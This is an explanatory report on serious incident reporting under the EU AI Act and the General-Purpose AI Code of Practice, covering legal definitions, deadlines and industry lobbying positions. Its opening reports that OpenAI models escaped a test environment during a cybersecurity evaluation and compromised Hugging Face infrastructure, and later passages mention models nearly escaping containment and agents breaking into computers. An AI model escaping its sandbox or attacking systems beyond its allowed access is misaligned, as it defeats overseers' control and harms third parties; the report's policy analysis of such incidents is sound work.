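# What AI companies and tech industry groups argued about serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act

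## What the AI Act and the Code of Practice require providers to report

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since August 2024. It requires companies that develop the most capable AI models to report any "serious incident" to the European Commission "without undue delay", but companies and regulators disagree about what those words cover. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the Commission. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argued that the Act made this incident reportable but might not cover future ones. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubted that the Act required the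 report at all.

Companies have argued both in their own names and through trade associations. CCIA Europe is the Brussels office of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. DIGITALEUROPE brings together large technology companies and national trade associations from across Europe. BSA, or the Business Software Alliance, represents business software makers such as Microsoft, Oracle and Salesforce.

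### The definition

Under Article 3(49) of the Act, an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four groups of harm:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- (b) a serious, irreversible disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- (c) a breach of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights;
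- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

An incident has to lead to one of these harms, so on a plain reading the definition excludes an alarming event that ended without any of them. Summaries sometimes word this more loosely. The law firm OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, for example, uses "causes or may cause", which would cover far more events. The phrase "directly or indirectly" does broaden the definition, because it includes harm that arrives through intermediate steps, such as a doctor acting on a system's wrong output.

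The thresholds are also uneven. Harm to health or property must be serious, and a disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. Group (c) has no such qualifier, so read literally, it could cover a single minor breach of, say, anti-discrimination law.

### Two duties

Two separate duties rely on this one definition, and a comment about one of them is not automatically a comment about the other.

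Under Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk must "keep track of, document, and report" relevant information about serious incidents and any measures that could correct them (quoted from Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*). A provider is the company that develops a model or system and places it on the EU market. "Systemic risk" is the Act's label for the most capable general-purpose models, and the Act presumes that a model belongs in this class once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and "as appropriate" to national authorities. The duty is one sentence long and does not set a deadline in days, list what a report must contain, or specify when the reporting period starts.

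Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning systems for uses that the Act treats as risky, to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples of these uses, including credit scoring, exam scoring and software that sorts job applicants' CVs.

*Article 73*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is much more detailed than Article 55. A provider must report immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must do so no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer (the organisation using the system, such as a bank or an employer) becomes aware of the incident. The limit drops to 10 days for a death and to two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread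 infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states.

A provider of a high-risk AI system that is short of time may file an incomplete report and complete it later. It must then investigate the incident, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could compromise a later inquiry into the causes. The authorities have seven days to take appropriate measures.

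Article 73 also requires less from companies that already report incidents under other EU laws. If those laws contain equivalent reporting duties, providers of many high-risk systems need to report only the fundamental-rights harms in group (c). The same limit applies to AI in medical devices.

One event can trigger both duties. If a software company builds a credit-scoring product on a large language model and the product unlawfully discriminates against applicants, the company would have to report it under Article 73, and the model's developer might have to report it under Article 55. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* advises companies subject to both regimes to align their reporting processes where they can.

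### A definition for systems, a duty for models

The definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) covers incidents and malfunctions of AI *systems*, but Article 55 binds providers of *models*. A model is the trained component, while a system is the product built around it, such as a chatbot with its interface, filters and tools.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does not settle how the two fit together. The Code, dated 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, covers incident reporting, but its glossary does not define "serious incident". Terms defined in Article 3 of the Act keep that meaning in the Code, and the Act's meaning prevails over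 any competing reading, so the Code inherits the "AI system" wording from the Act's definition of "serious incident".

The rest of the chapter is nonetheless about models. Its deadlines depend on the "involvement of their model" in an incident, and the glossary entry for "resolved" refers to "a serious incident of a model". The most natural reading that reconciles the texts is that the incident happens in a system, and the model's provider reports it if the model was involved. This works well enough for a chatbot or coding agent already on sale, since people encounter the model only inside a system.

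Signatories to the Code of Practice commit to tracking and reporting incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which Samwald and colleagues interpret as including development before a model reaches the market. But Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before release from the Act's scope, except for testing in real-world conditions. For an unreleased model, a signatory could therefore have committed under the Code to report incidents that the Act does not require it to report.

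### Commitment 9, step by step

Commitment 9 is the part of the Safety and Security chapter that turns Article 55's one sentence into a procedure.

To find out about serious incidents, signatories to the Code of Practice use their own monitoring of released models and review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. To make reporting easier, they must also tell users, and companies that modify or build on the model, about any direct channels for reporting to the signatory or the authorities.

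For each serious incident the signatory then records and reports at least nine items, to the best of its knowledge:

1. when the incident began and ended, at least approximately;
2. the harm, and who suffered it;
3. the chain of events that led to it;
4. the model involved;
5. what material there is on the model's involvement;
6. what the signatory has done or intends to do in response;
7. what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do;
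8. a root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed or that someone got around;
9. any patterns in the signatory's monitoring data that plausibly connect to the incident, including data on near misses.

The Code's glossary defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. The Act does not use the term, and the Code does not call for a separate report on near misses. The Code includes them only as supporting data under the ninth item, once an actual incident has occurred, and in the signatory's own risk assessments.

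The first seven items go into an initial report. Its deadline depends on the harm, and most deadlines match those in Article 73.

| Type of harm | Commitment 9: initial report | Article 73: outer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of model weights | 5 days | No separate category |
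| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |
| Widespread infringement | No separate category | 2 days |

Under Article 73, the outer limit for reporting runs from awareness of the incident, but under Commitment 9 it runs from the day the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. That may be much later, since a developer can read about a death in the newspaper weeks before learning that the person had been using its chatbot. A signatory cannot wait for proof, however, because the deadlines also apply where it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. The Code allows an exception in "exceptional circumstances", which it does not define.

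The five-day row covers cybersecurity breaches, which are not among the four groups of harm in Article 3(49), and the glossary gives the Act's definition priority over the Code's wording. A company could therefore argue that a cyberattack by its model is reportable only if it also causes, for instance, serious harm to property or a breach of data protection obligations. The opposing argument is that the drafters were unlikely to set a deadline for cyberattacks and stolen weights if they thought such events usually fell outside the duty. The Code's measures are also meant to be interpreted in light of their purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. Both readings are reasonable, and the difference between them matters a great deal now that AI agents can break into other companies' computers.

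After the initial report, a signatory with an unresolved incident sends an update at least every four weeks. It sends a final report, with all nine items, within 60 days of resolving the incident. An incident is resolved once the signatory has adopted corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to deal with the related systemic risks. If a provider learned on 1 March that its model had been involved in a death, its initial report would be due by 11 March. If it filed on that day, its first update would be due by 8 April. If it then resolved the incident on 20 April, its final report would be due by 19 June. There is no limit on how long a signatory may take to resolve an incident, so the regular updates are the main safeguard against long delays.

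Some provisions reduce the reporting burden. A signatory can record that it does not yet have a piece of information, the level of detail depends on the severity of the incident, and one report can cover several similar incidents within the same reporting period. Signatories keep their documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later.

Samwald and colleagues state in a recital, one of the explanatory clauses at the front of the chapter, that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. They also explain that companies have to start keeping records before anything goes wrong, because by the time a company hears of an incident, the relevant information may be scattered or overwritten. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares the no-admission principle to data-breach notification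 under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, where a report does not automatically bring a sanction, but adds that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice. Some caution seems right, because a recital in a voluntary code would probably do little to stop a claimant from using a company's report against it in a lawsuit.

The Commission published a reporting template for general-purpose models on 4 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, the template's fields follow the information that Commitment 9 requires. act legal noticed that the template has no field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, although the procedure runs in those stages.

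This timetable does not bind a company that has not signed the Code. Such a company must still report "without undue delay" under Article 55 and show the Commission by other means that it complies. Signing is not a complete defence, because under the Code's objectives adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Only a harmonised standard, a technical standard that the EU formally recognises, would give providers a legal presumption of conformity. As of October 2026 the Commission had not asked for one on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

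### When the duties apply

The duties for general-purpose AI models, including those in Article 55, have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Its powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and on 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can now fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

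Article 73 kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, even though the EU amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone the main high-risk rules. The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved those rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement covers only certain sections of Chapter III, as the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* shows, and Article 73 belongs to a different chapter.

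The high-risk reporting duty in Article 73 is already formally in force, but it has very little to apply to because the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk are among the postponed sections. Probably no one will owe such a report before December 2027.

The Commission also does not appear to have finished its guidance on Article 73, which the Act required by 2 August 2025. It released a draft on 26 September 2025 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025) and took comments until 7 November. Much of the industry's most detailed comment on the meaning of "serious incident" came in response to this draft, although it covers only high-risk systems and expressly leaves aside the Article 55 duty (European Commission, 2025).

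## How narrow industry groups wanted the definition to be

The AI Act defines "serious incident" but not "incident". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, which applies only to high-risk AI systems, lists misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour as examples of incidents or malfunctions. It describes a malfunction as any failure to perform as intended or to meet the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation. By that standard, most AI systems probably have an incident every day.

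Almost none of these incidents would need a report, because an incident is reportable only when it leads to one of the harms in Article 3(49). If a tool for sorting job applications goes offline for an afternoon, that is an incident, but the provider doesn't have to report it. One of the Commission's examples of a reportable case is a tool that discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, after which the employer considers only the remaining candidates.

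The dispute is therefore mostly about how severe the harm has to be. The Commission's draft sets a fairly low threshold for health, where a hospital stay or the temporary impairment of a bodily function can qualify. Property must have become unusable for its purpose, with damage above 5% of the purchase price. The threshold is highest for critical infrastructure, where the disruption must be irreversible, such as when a disabled power substation would take years to replace. A provider that cannot tell within two days whether a disruption is irreversible should still file an initial report.

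### Routine glitches and early warning

BSA responded to the consultation on this draft, so its comments concern Article 73, not Article 55. BSA (2025) summarised its submission as a request for clear rules, alignment with existing EU frameworks and "proportionality in what qualifies as a 'serious incident'". Two days later, BSA wrote in *EU: BSA Calls for Smarter, Streamlined AI Incident Oversight* (2025) that reporting should focus on harms such as those that materially affect people's health or safety, disrupt critical infrastructure or "seriously infringe fundamental rights". Hadrien Valembois, a policy manager at BSA, said that if organisations had to send an alert every time a model "hiccups", the system would become "noisy, costly, and less capable of spotting the serious incidents".

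BSA's reasoning is sound as far as it goes. National authorities have seven days to act on each report, and staff who spend that week on a report of a brief outage have less time for one about a death. But the Commission had not proposed to collect reports of minor problems. It had made much the same argument as BSA in its own draft, saying that the focus on serious incidents has "an important filtering function" because authorities would otherwise receive information that calls for no action.

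BSA's worry makes more sense as a prediction about how companies would behave. A company that is unsure what it must report may report everything to be safe, and the four examples of malfunctions could encourage that if read on their own. Adding one sentence to the final guidance, stating that companies need not report a malfunction unless it leads to a listed harm, would address most of the objection.

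The argument for a lower threshold is that it would give authorities earlier warning. The Commission lists early identification of harmful patterns first among the purposes of Article 73, and BSA supports that aim. But a pattern often consists of cases that look minor individually. If a credit-scoring system wrongly rejects one or two applicants with the same kind of surname at each of ten banks, each bank sees a couple of odd decisions, and only a provider or authority that hears from all ten can see the fault.

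Article 73 already provides weak early warning, because its warnings begin only after the first harm. It does not require reports on what the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries whose definitions the Commission cites, calls an "AI hazard", meaning an event in which an AI system is potentially harmful. A narrower definition would delay the warnings further.

### The missing "serious"

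BSA wrote "seriously infringe", but the word "seriously" does not appear in group (c) of the Act's definition, which covers fundamental rights. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents banks and brokers, complained in its *Consultation Response Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) that this omission "creates ambiguity". Its members will often be deployers, using scoring or recruitment systems that other companies built.

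The Commission had tried to solve the problem by reading group (c) narrowly. It argued that, because Article 73 is about serious incidents, only infringements that significantly interfere with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights "on a large scale" are reportable. AFME correctly objected that the draft elsewhere seems to include single incidents. In one of the Commission's examples of indirect harm, a credit-scoring system wrongly flags only one person as unreliable, and the lender then refuses the loan.

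AFME asked for objective criteria and pointed to the 5% figure for property as a model. It also asked whether the large-scale test applies to deployers. It did not suggest a figure for fundamental rights, though the online form left little room for detail. *AIAL's comments for Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions Draft Guidance* (Pandit, 2025) expands on the answers from the AI Accountability Lab, a research group, because the form had an "extremely short character limit".

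A numerical threshold would help a bank's compliance staff, but a workable one is hard to set. Suppose a recruitment tool turns away four people at one small employer because of their ethnicity. If 500 employers use the tool with the same result, it turns away 2,000. Employers that each applied a threshold to their own cases would miss the scale of the problem. The provider would catch it if it applied the threshold across all its customers and they passed on what they saw.

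The "large scale" test also has a legal weakness, because those words do not appear in Article 3(49). The OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, which the Commission reproduces in a footnote, requires a "serious" violation of human rights or a "serious" breach of obligations. The EU's legislators used very similar wording without the word "serious". Companies can argue that this was an oversight that guidance should correct. Supporters of wider reporting can argue that legislators omitted the word deliberately because they considered any breach of such obligations serious enough. The Commission's guidance cannot settle the matter, since only the EU's courts can give a binding interpretation.

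### "Report once"

Banks already report many technical failures under other laws, and AFME wanted those reports to be enough. The Commission had asked which existing duties are equivalent to Article 73. AFME answered "always" for three laws: the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers technology failures at financial firms; the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products; and the GDPR. It said the only incidents it could identify outside these laws were breaches of fundamental rights, and it considered reports on those to duplicate GDPR reports. It therefore asked for a full exemption on a "report once" principle. BSA also urged policymakers to avoid overlapping reports under AI and cybersecurity laws, but in less detail.

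Under Article 73, providers with equivalent duties under other laws already often need to report only fundamental-rights harms. The Commission's draft applies that rule to companies covered by DORA, NIS2 (the EU's main cybersecurity directive) and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, which protects essential services. AFME wanted to remove this remaining duty as well, which would leave banks with almost nothing to report under Article 73.

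One of AFME's own examples shows what authorities would lose. A company's update to a general-purpose model introduces a bias into a recruitment system built on it, which starts to exclude candidates from a particular group. AFME offered this as a case of overlap with employment law. Discrimination law may give the rejected candidates a claim, but it does not generally require anyone to tell an authority that a model update caused the problem. The GDPR's notification duty doesn't apply either, because it covers security breaches that expose, alter or destroy personal data, and no such breach occurred here. Other systems built on the same model may well have acquired the same bias.

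AFME's second example is a closer case. A faulty data feed leaves the records of clients from one area incomplete, and a credit-scoring system then repeatedly misjudges those clients. If a security failure caused the problem, a data protection authority might want to hear about it. But a GDPR notification would mainly describe what happened to the data, and might not explain what the scoring system did with it.

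The Commission gives a similar example from the energy sector. An AI system that decides where to cut power during shortages uses a stand-in for household income and systematically cuts off low-income areas. An operator might report the power cuts under cybersecurity or infrastructure rules, but those rules are about service disruption, while the discrimination lies in how the system chose whom to disconnect.

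Industry still has a fair complaint about paperwork. The Commission put off explaining how Article 73 fits with several other laws, and it accepted that makers of products such as machinery and toys may have to report the same incident twice. AFME asked the Commission to speed up that guidance and made two practical suggestions that would not reduce the information authorities receive. The AI Act's reporting template could include the reference number of a related GDPR notification, and any future EU reporting hub could also accept AI Act reports.

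As a different remedy for duplicate reporting, DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital simplification package: Our cyber recommendations* (2025), published on 4 June, proposes one harmonised threshold based on the "significant incident" in NIS2, which it describes as severe operational disruption or considerable damage. Each law could still interpret the threshold in its own context. The paper names NIS2, the Cyber Resilience Act and the GDPR, and extends its recommendations to laws on finance, health data and critical entities, but it does not name the AI Act. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital simplification package: Our AI recommendations* (2025), issued the same day, proposes deleting several AI Act duties, including registration of high-risk systems, but contains nothing on serious incident reporting.

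DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (February 2026) argued that AI incident reports under Article 73 would often overlap with reports under NIS2, the GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act, and should go through the single entry point that the Commission had proposed for cyber and data incidents. This request did not include a reporting threshold, so DIGITALEUROPE's papers do not support the claim that it wanted the NIS2 threshold for AI incidents.

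The NIS2 threshold would fit AI badly. NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, and a recruitment tool can discriminate for years without doing any of that. But for critical infrastructure, the NIS2 test would widen the AI Act's definition. It includes incidents that are only "capable of causing" severe disruption, as the Commission notes, while the AI Act requires a disruption that has happened and is irreversible. A shared reporting channel seems a better way to avoid duplicate reporting, because it saves companies work and still gives authorities the information.

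### Whether the Code goes beyond the Act

Complaints about the Code of Practice concern the other duty, in Article 55, and most do not mention incidents. On 10 July 2025, the day the final Code came out, CCIA Europe said that key measures "still go beyond the AI Act's agreed scope and objectives". It objected to external evaluations and to parts of the copyright chapter, including complaint handling and requirements for search engines, but did not name incident reporting. BSA was more positive, welcoming "better alignment with the scope of the AI Act", according to Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025).

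An April letter from national digital associations, *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* (2025), comes closer to the subject. It responded to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), where the associations saw "heavy and complicated requirements and reporting obligations" at odds with the Commission's promise to simplify regulation. The published letter lists fifteen signatories, though Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* counted twelve. The associations did not name incident reporting either, and "reporting obligations" could just as easily refer to the reports on each model's risks that the draft also required from providers.

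Similarly, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* criticizes "scope creep" in copyright and third-party risk assessments but does not mention serious incidents. The unsigned paper, which is in the German parliament's lobby register, is about the code's second draft.

Two other papers in the same register discuss incident reporting. In *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a group of model providers objected that the incident commitment would bind signatories to AI Office guidance and templates that did not yet exist. They wanted to promise only to consider such documents, presumably so that later guidance could not expand their duty after they had signed. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper, recommends removing the obligation to track, document and report near misses, and making any reporting beyond confirmed serious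 incidents voluntary. It argues that the Act covers only confirmed incidents and that companies have limited resources for responding to them.

The complaint about scope is mostly weak when applied to the final text of Commitment 9. Every category of harm in that text comes from Article 3(49) except serious cybersecurity breaches, which have a five-day reporting deadline.

Under a narrow definition, a company could reasonably argue that the Act does not require it to report the theft of its model weights, even if criminals now have a dangerous model. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A thief who copies them leaves the original intact, so the theft would probably fail the property test in the Commission's draft, which requires the property to become unusable. The Commission wrote that test for high-risk systems, but a lawyer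 would naturally look to it here. Nobody would have been hurt yet, and unless the thief also took personal data, it is hard to say which fundamental-rights obligation the theft breached.

A good reply is that Article 55 separately obliges these providers to protect their models against cyber threats, so reports on failures of that protection fit the Act's purpose, whatever the wording of Article 3(49). The Commission also acknowledges that Article 3(49) defines serious incidents "only in relation to AI systems", and it refers model providers to Commitment 9 and to its separate guidelines on general-purpose models. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed the Code as "an adequate voluntary tool", according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. That does not mean the Act requires everything in the Code, and there is real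 doubt that it requires providers to report cybersecurity breaches.

The final Code is much closer to what industry wanted on near misses. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* describes the third draft as requiring signatories to report them. In the final version, near misses are only supporting data in a report about an actual incident, so little of the reporting burden remains. The change also weakens early warning, because if a model nearly escapes its test environment a dozen times, Commitment 9 does not require its developer to report any of those events until a serious incident occurs.

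## What industry groups said about causation and deadlines

A harm is reportable only if an AI system or model led to it, and providers often have to judge this with little information. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, which covers only high-risk AI systems, uses what lawyers call a "but-for" test. An incident or malfunction is causal if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. Because of the words "concrete form", a system's error that brings a terminally ill patient's death forward by six months still counts as causing that death.

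An incident is also reportable if an AI system causes serious harm indirectly. In one of the Commission's examples, a system analyses a medical image incorrectly, a physician relies on the analysis and chooses the wrong treatment, and the patient is harmed.

The draft also limits how far the causal chain extends. It excludes incidents due to "unexpected errors" by users, and it covers misuse only if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable. These limits are hard to apply to the medical example, because the physician also made an error. Presumably the Commission considers it foreseeable that a busy doctor will trust a tool designed for doctors to rely on. An incident caused by a doctor opening the wrong patient's scan would clearly be excluded. It is less clear whether an incident should be reported if the doctor overlooked a warning that the image was too blurred for a reliable analysis.

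### "Likely" and "indirect" together

AFME, the banking association, disagreed with the Commission's examples of indirect causation. It wrote that it was "confusing" to combine "likely to be causal" with "indirect causality" "without quantitative criteria". It also said the guidance did not need more examples, so it apparently wanted a clearer rule, though it did not propose one.

A causal chain can be less likely than not even when each step is more likely than not, which supports the objection. Suppose investigators think there is a 70% chance that the wrong image analysis changed the doctor's decision and, if it did, a 60% chance that the changed decision harmed the patient. The chance that the system's error caused the harm is then 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The Commission's draft uses both "reasonably likely" and "more probable" in the same parenthesis, and 42% might well satisfy the first phrase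 but not the second.

A numerical threshold would remove the ambiguity on paper, but within days of an incident, providers will rarely have the figures to apply it. A lender can rerun a credit-scoring system with corrected data to see whether the score changes, but no one can rerun a doctor's decision that way. The Commission would help more by picking one of its two phrases and stating that providers should judge the causal chain as a whole. "Reasonably likely" fits the Act better, because the duty to report under Article 73 starts at a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link.

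### What a model provider can see

The causal chain is usually longer for general-purpose models, because another company has built the product around the model. The Code of Practice also covers harm that a model causes "directly or indirectly", but it does not define causation, and the Commission's draft guidance does not cover these models. If a hospital's diagnostic product contains a general-purpose model, the model's developer may have to separate the model's contribution to any harm from those of the product's filters and the doctor.

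In spring 2025, CCIA Europe made an argument about model evaluations, or tests of a model's capabilities and risks, that seems relevant to incident reporting. *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, a post on its blog, the Disruptive Competition Project, criticised the third draft of the Code for requiring evaluations to account for how a model is integrated into systems, "despite providers' lack of visibility into downstream use". The German internet industry association eco argued in its *Positionpaper on the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that providers cannot foresee every use of a model and so cannot fully prevent it from manipulating people. Neither document mentions incident reporting.

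The argument is much weaker for incident reporting than for evaluation, because a provider has to describe a use that has already happened rather than imagine future ones. A developer can't predict every company that will put its model into a tool for sorting emergency patients, but once a hospital reports that such a tool contributed to a death, the developer has a specific use to investigate.

Access to information remains a problem because the customer may hold the prompts, the logs and the doctor's notes, and a developer that lets anyone download its model may have no contact with the people who run it. Microsoft came closest to making this point. Its German subsidiary sent the economy ministry two papers on drafts of the Code, according to an entry in the German parliament's Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*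 (2026). It sent *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* on 10 February 2025 and *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* on 8 April.

The February paper discusses monitoring after release, not incident reporting directly. It argues that monitoring how customers use a model raises privacy problems and can conflict with the requirements of highly regulated customers. The paper says it "would suffice" for model providers to receive reports from system providers and deployers, investigate them and act where appropriate.

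Microsoft's concern about privacy is reasonable, since few hospitals would want a model developer to read their prompts. But a developer that only waits for reports depends on other companies to notice problems and pass them on. Under the Act, a deployer of a high-risk AI system must tell the system's provider about a serious incident, but need not tell the developer of the underlying model. If ten hospitals use ten products built on the same model, each may treat a shared fault as a bug in its own supplier's product.

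Commitment 9 addresses most of the access problem without requiring developers to have access to their customers' systems. Signatories report "to the best of their knowledge", record what information they do not yet have, and redact what other EU laws protect. A developer without access to a hospital's logs can therefore still file a valid initial report.

The final report is harder because it must include a root cause analysis with the model's outputs and the inputs behind them. If the model ran on the hospital's own computers, the developer may never get that material. The Code's provision on gaps refers to information signatories do not *yet* have, which suggests its drafters expected them to get it later. The phrase "best of their knowledge" probably excuses a permanent gap, but the AI Office could reasonably ask what the developer did to fill it. Otherwise, companies that know less about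 how customers use their models would have less to report.

### 24 hours for deployers, 15 days for providers

AFME also complained about deadlines under Article 73. Under the draft guidance, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider "immediately", which the Commission interprets as within 24 hours, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. AFME pointed out that providers have 15 days to report and called it "unclear why different timelines apply".

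One likely reason is that the deployer reports that something went wrong, while the provider has to work out whether its system caused it. The provider's time limit can also run from the day the deployer became aware of the incident, so a bank that waited ten days to report could leave its provider with only five. The limit for a disruption of critical infrastructure is two days, so a deployer that took three would already have made the provider late.

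AFME's argument about reports to the authorities is stronger. A bank that deploys an AI system would have to contact them within a day, before the provider has had time to find a cause, even though the bank probably knows much less about the system. AFME suggested that the bank shouldn't have to report if the provider does. But on the first day the bank can't know whether the provider will report two weeks later. The final guidance could instead accept a very short notice from the bank and leave the analysis to the provider.

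AFME also asked for guidance on when a deployer must take over the provider's reporting duty. Under the draft, this happens when the deployer "is not able to reach the provider", and the 24-hour limit makes the meaning of that phrase important. A bankrupt supplier clearly cannot be reached, but it is less clear whether an email left unanswered over a weekend counts. In either case, the bank might have to investigate software it did not write and cannot inspect. AFME wanted the exemption for incidents already reported under other laws, such as DORA, to apply here as well.

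The Code sets no deadline for deployers.

### Repairing a system before telling the authorities

Article 73 requires providers to notify the authorities before they alter a system during an investigation in a way that could compromise a later inquiry. The Commission's draft lists changes that may count, including software updates, hardware replacements and configuration changes to the components involved. It also lists overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files.

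AFME replied that responding to an incident generally involves those updates, replacements and configuration changes. It wanted the restriction to cover only actions that "may significantly affect" an investigation.

The rule requires a provider to notify the authorities before installing a fix, but not to wait for their permission. Even a short delay can do damage, though. A credit-scoring system that is rejecting applicants because of their ethnicity shouldn't keep running overnight while a compliance officer drafts a notice.

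AFME could also have argued from the wording of the Act, but did not. Article 73 restricts *investigations* that alter a system, while the Commission's draft extends the notice requirement to "any change" that could negatively affect the assessment. That could include an emergency repair, which is not obviously an investigation.

AFME's word "significantly" would not solve the problem, because a company would have to judge whether a change was significant before it knew what caused the incident. An engineer may restore last month's version of a system as a routine fix and erase the only evidence that this month's update was at fault. The guidance could let providers repair a system at once if they first save a copy of it and its logs. The copy would not capture everything, such as a live data feed that has since changed, but this approach would protect both the evidence and the people the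 system is harming.

Commitment 9 has no equivalent restriction. A signatory can change its model first and describe the change in its report.

### 72 hours, and when the clock starts

DIGITALEUROPE discussed reporting deadlines in its June 2025 paper on cybersecurity laws, which does not name the AI Act. NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act require an early warning within 24 hours, and DORA gives financial firms four hours for a first notification. DIGITALEUROPE argued that the 24-hour deadline pushes companies to submit "speculative or incomplete information". It proposed a single 72-hour deadline, modelled on the GDPR, with no early warning required.

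The 72-hour deadline is a day longer than the Code's limit for critical infrastructure but shorter than its deadlines for every other type of harm, so applying it to AI incidents would make most reports due sooner. The paper therefore isn't evidence that DIGITALEUROPE found the AI deadlines too tight.

In a footnote to the same paper that matters more for AI incidents, DIGITALEUROPE wanted EU law to adopt a common meaning of "becoming aware", in line with existing guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities. A company that heard of a possible breach could first investigate briefly, and would count as aware only once it had reasonably confirmed the breach. The 72 hours would start then.

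The Code counts the days from when a signatory becomes "aware of the involvement" of its model, so a company could similarly argue that suspicion is not awareness. But then a company that only suspected involvement could never miss a deadline, and the Code's words about reasonable suspicion would have almost no purpose. The more natural reading is that the count starts once the suspicion is reasonably likely to be correct.

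It is less clear whether industry criticism changed the deadlines during drafting. The third draft came out on 11 March 2025, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Its main commitment on incidents is almost the same as the final one, and both call for resources that reflect the severity of the incident and the model's involvement. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* commits signatories to "setting up processes" for reporting, and the final text to "implementing appropriate processes and measures". The draft commitment leaves the conditions for reporting to four detailed measures in a separate document, so comparing the commitments does not show whether the triggers or deadlines changed.

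Microsoft and eco criticized other deadlines in the third draft, but neither objected in its paper to the time allowed for incident reports. eco called it impractical to send the AI Office an assessment of a company's safety framework within five working days. In its April paper, Microsoft objected to a detailed risk assessment due four weeks after a provider first notified the authorities of a model.

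Microsoft's *Key Considerations* asks for mandatory reporting to be limited to "confirmed serious incidents." The request comes in a passage about near misses, so "confirmed" most likely means that harm actually occurred. The paper does not argue that the duty to report should begin only once a company has proved that its model caused the harm.

The deadline for the initial report depends on when the provider first suspects its model was involved. In a hypothetical case, someone steals a model's weights, and on 1 September the provider, which has signed the Code, comes to suspect with reasonable likelihood that its model was involved. The Code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so the initial report is due by 6 September. The first update is due four weeks after that report, by 4 October. If the provider resolves the incident on 20 October, it needs no second update,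 and its final report is due 60 days later, by 19 December.

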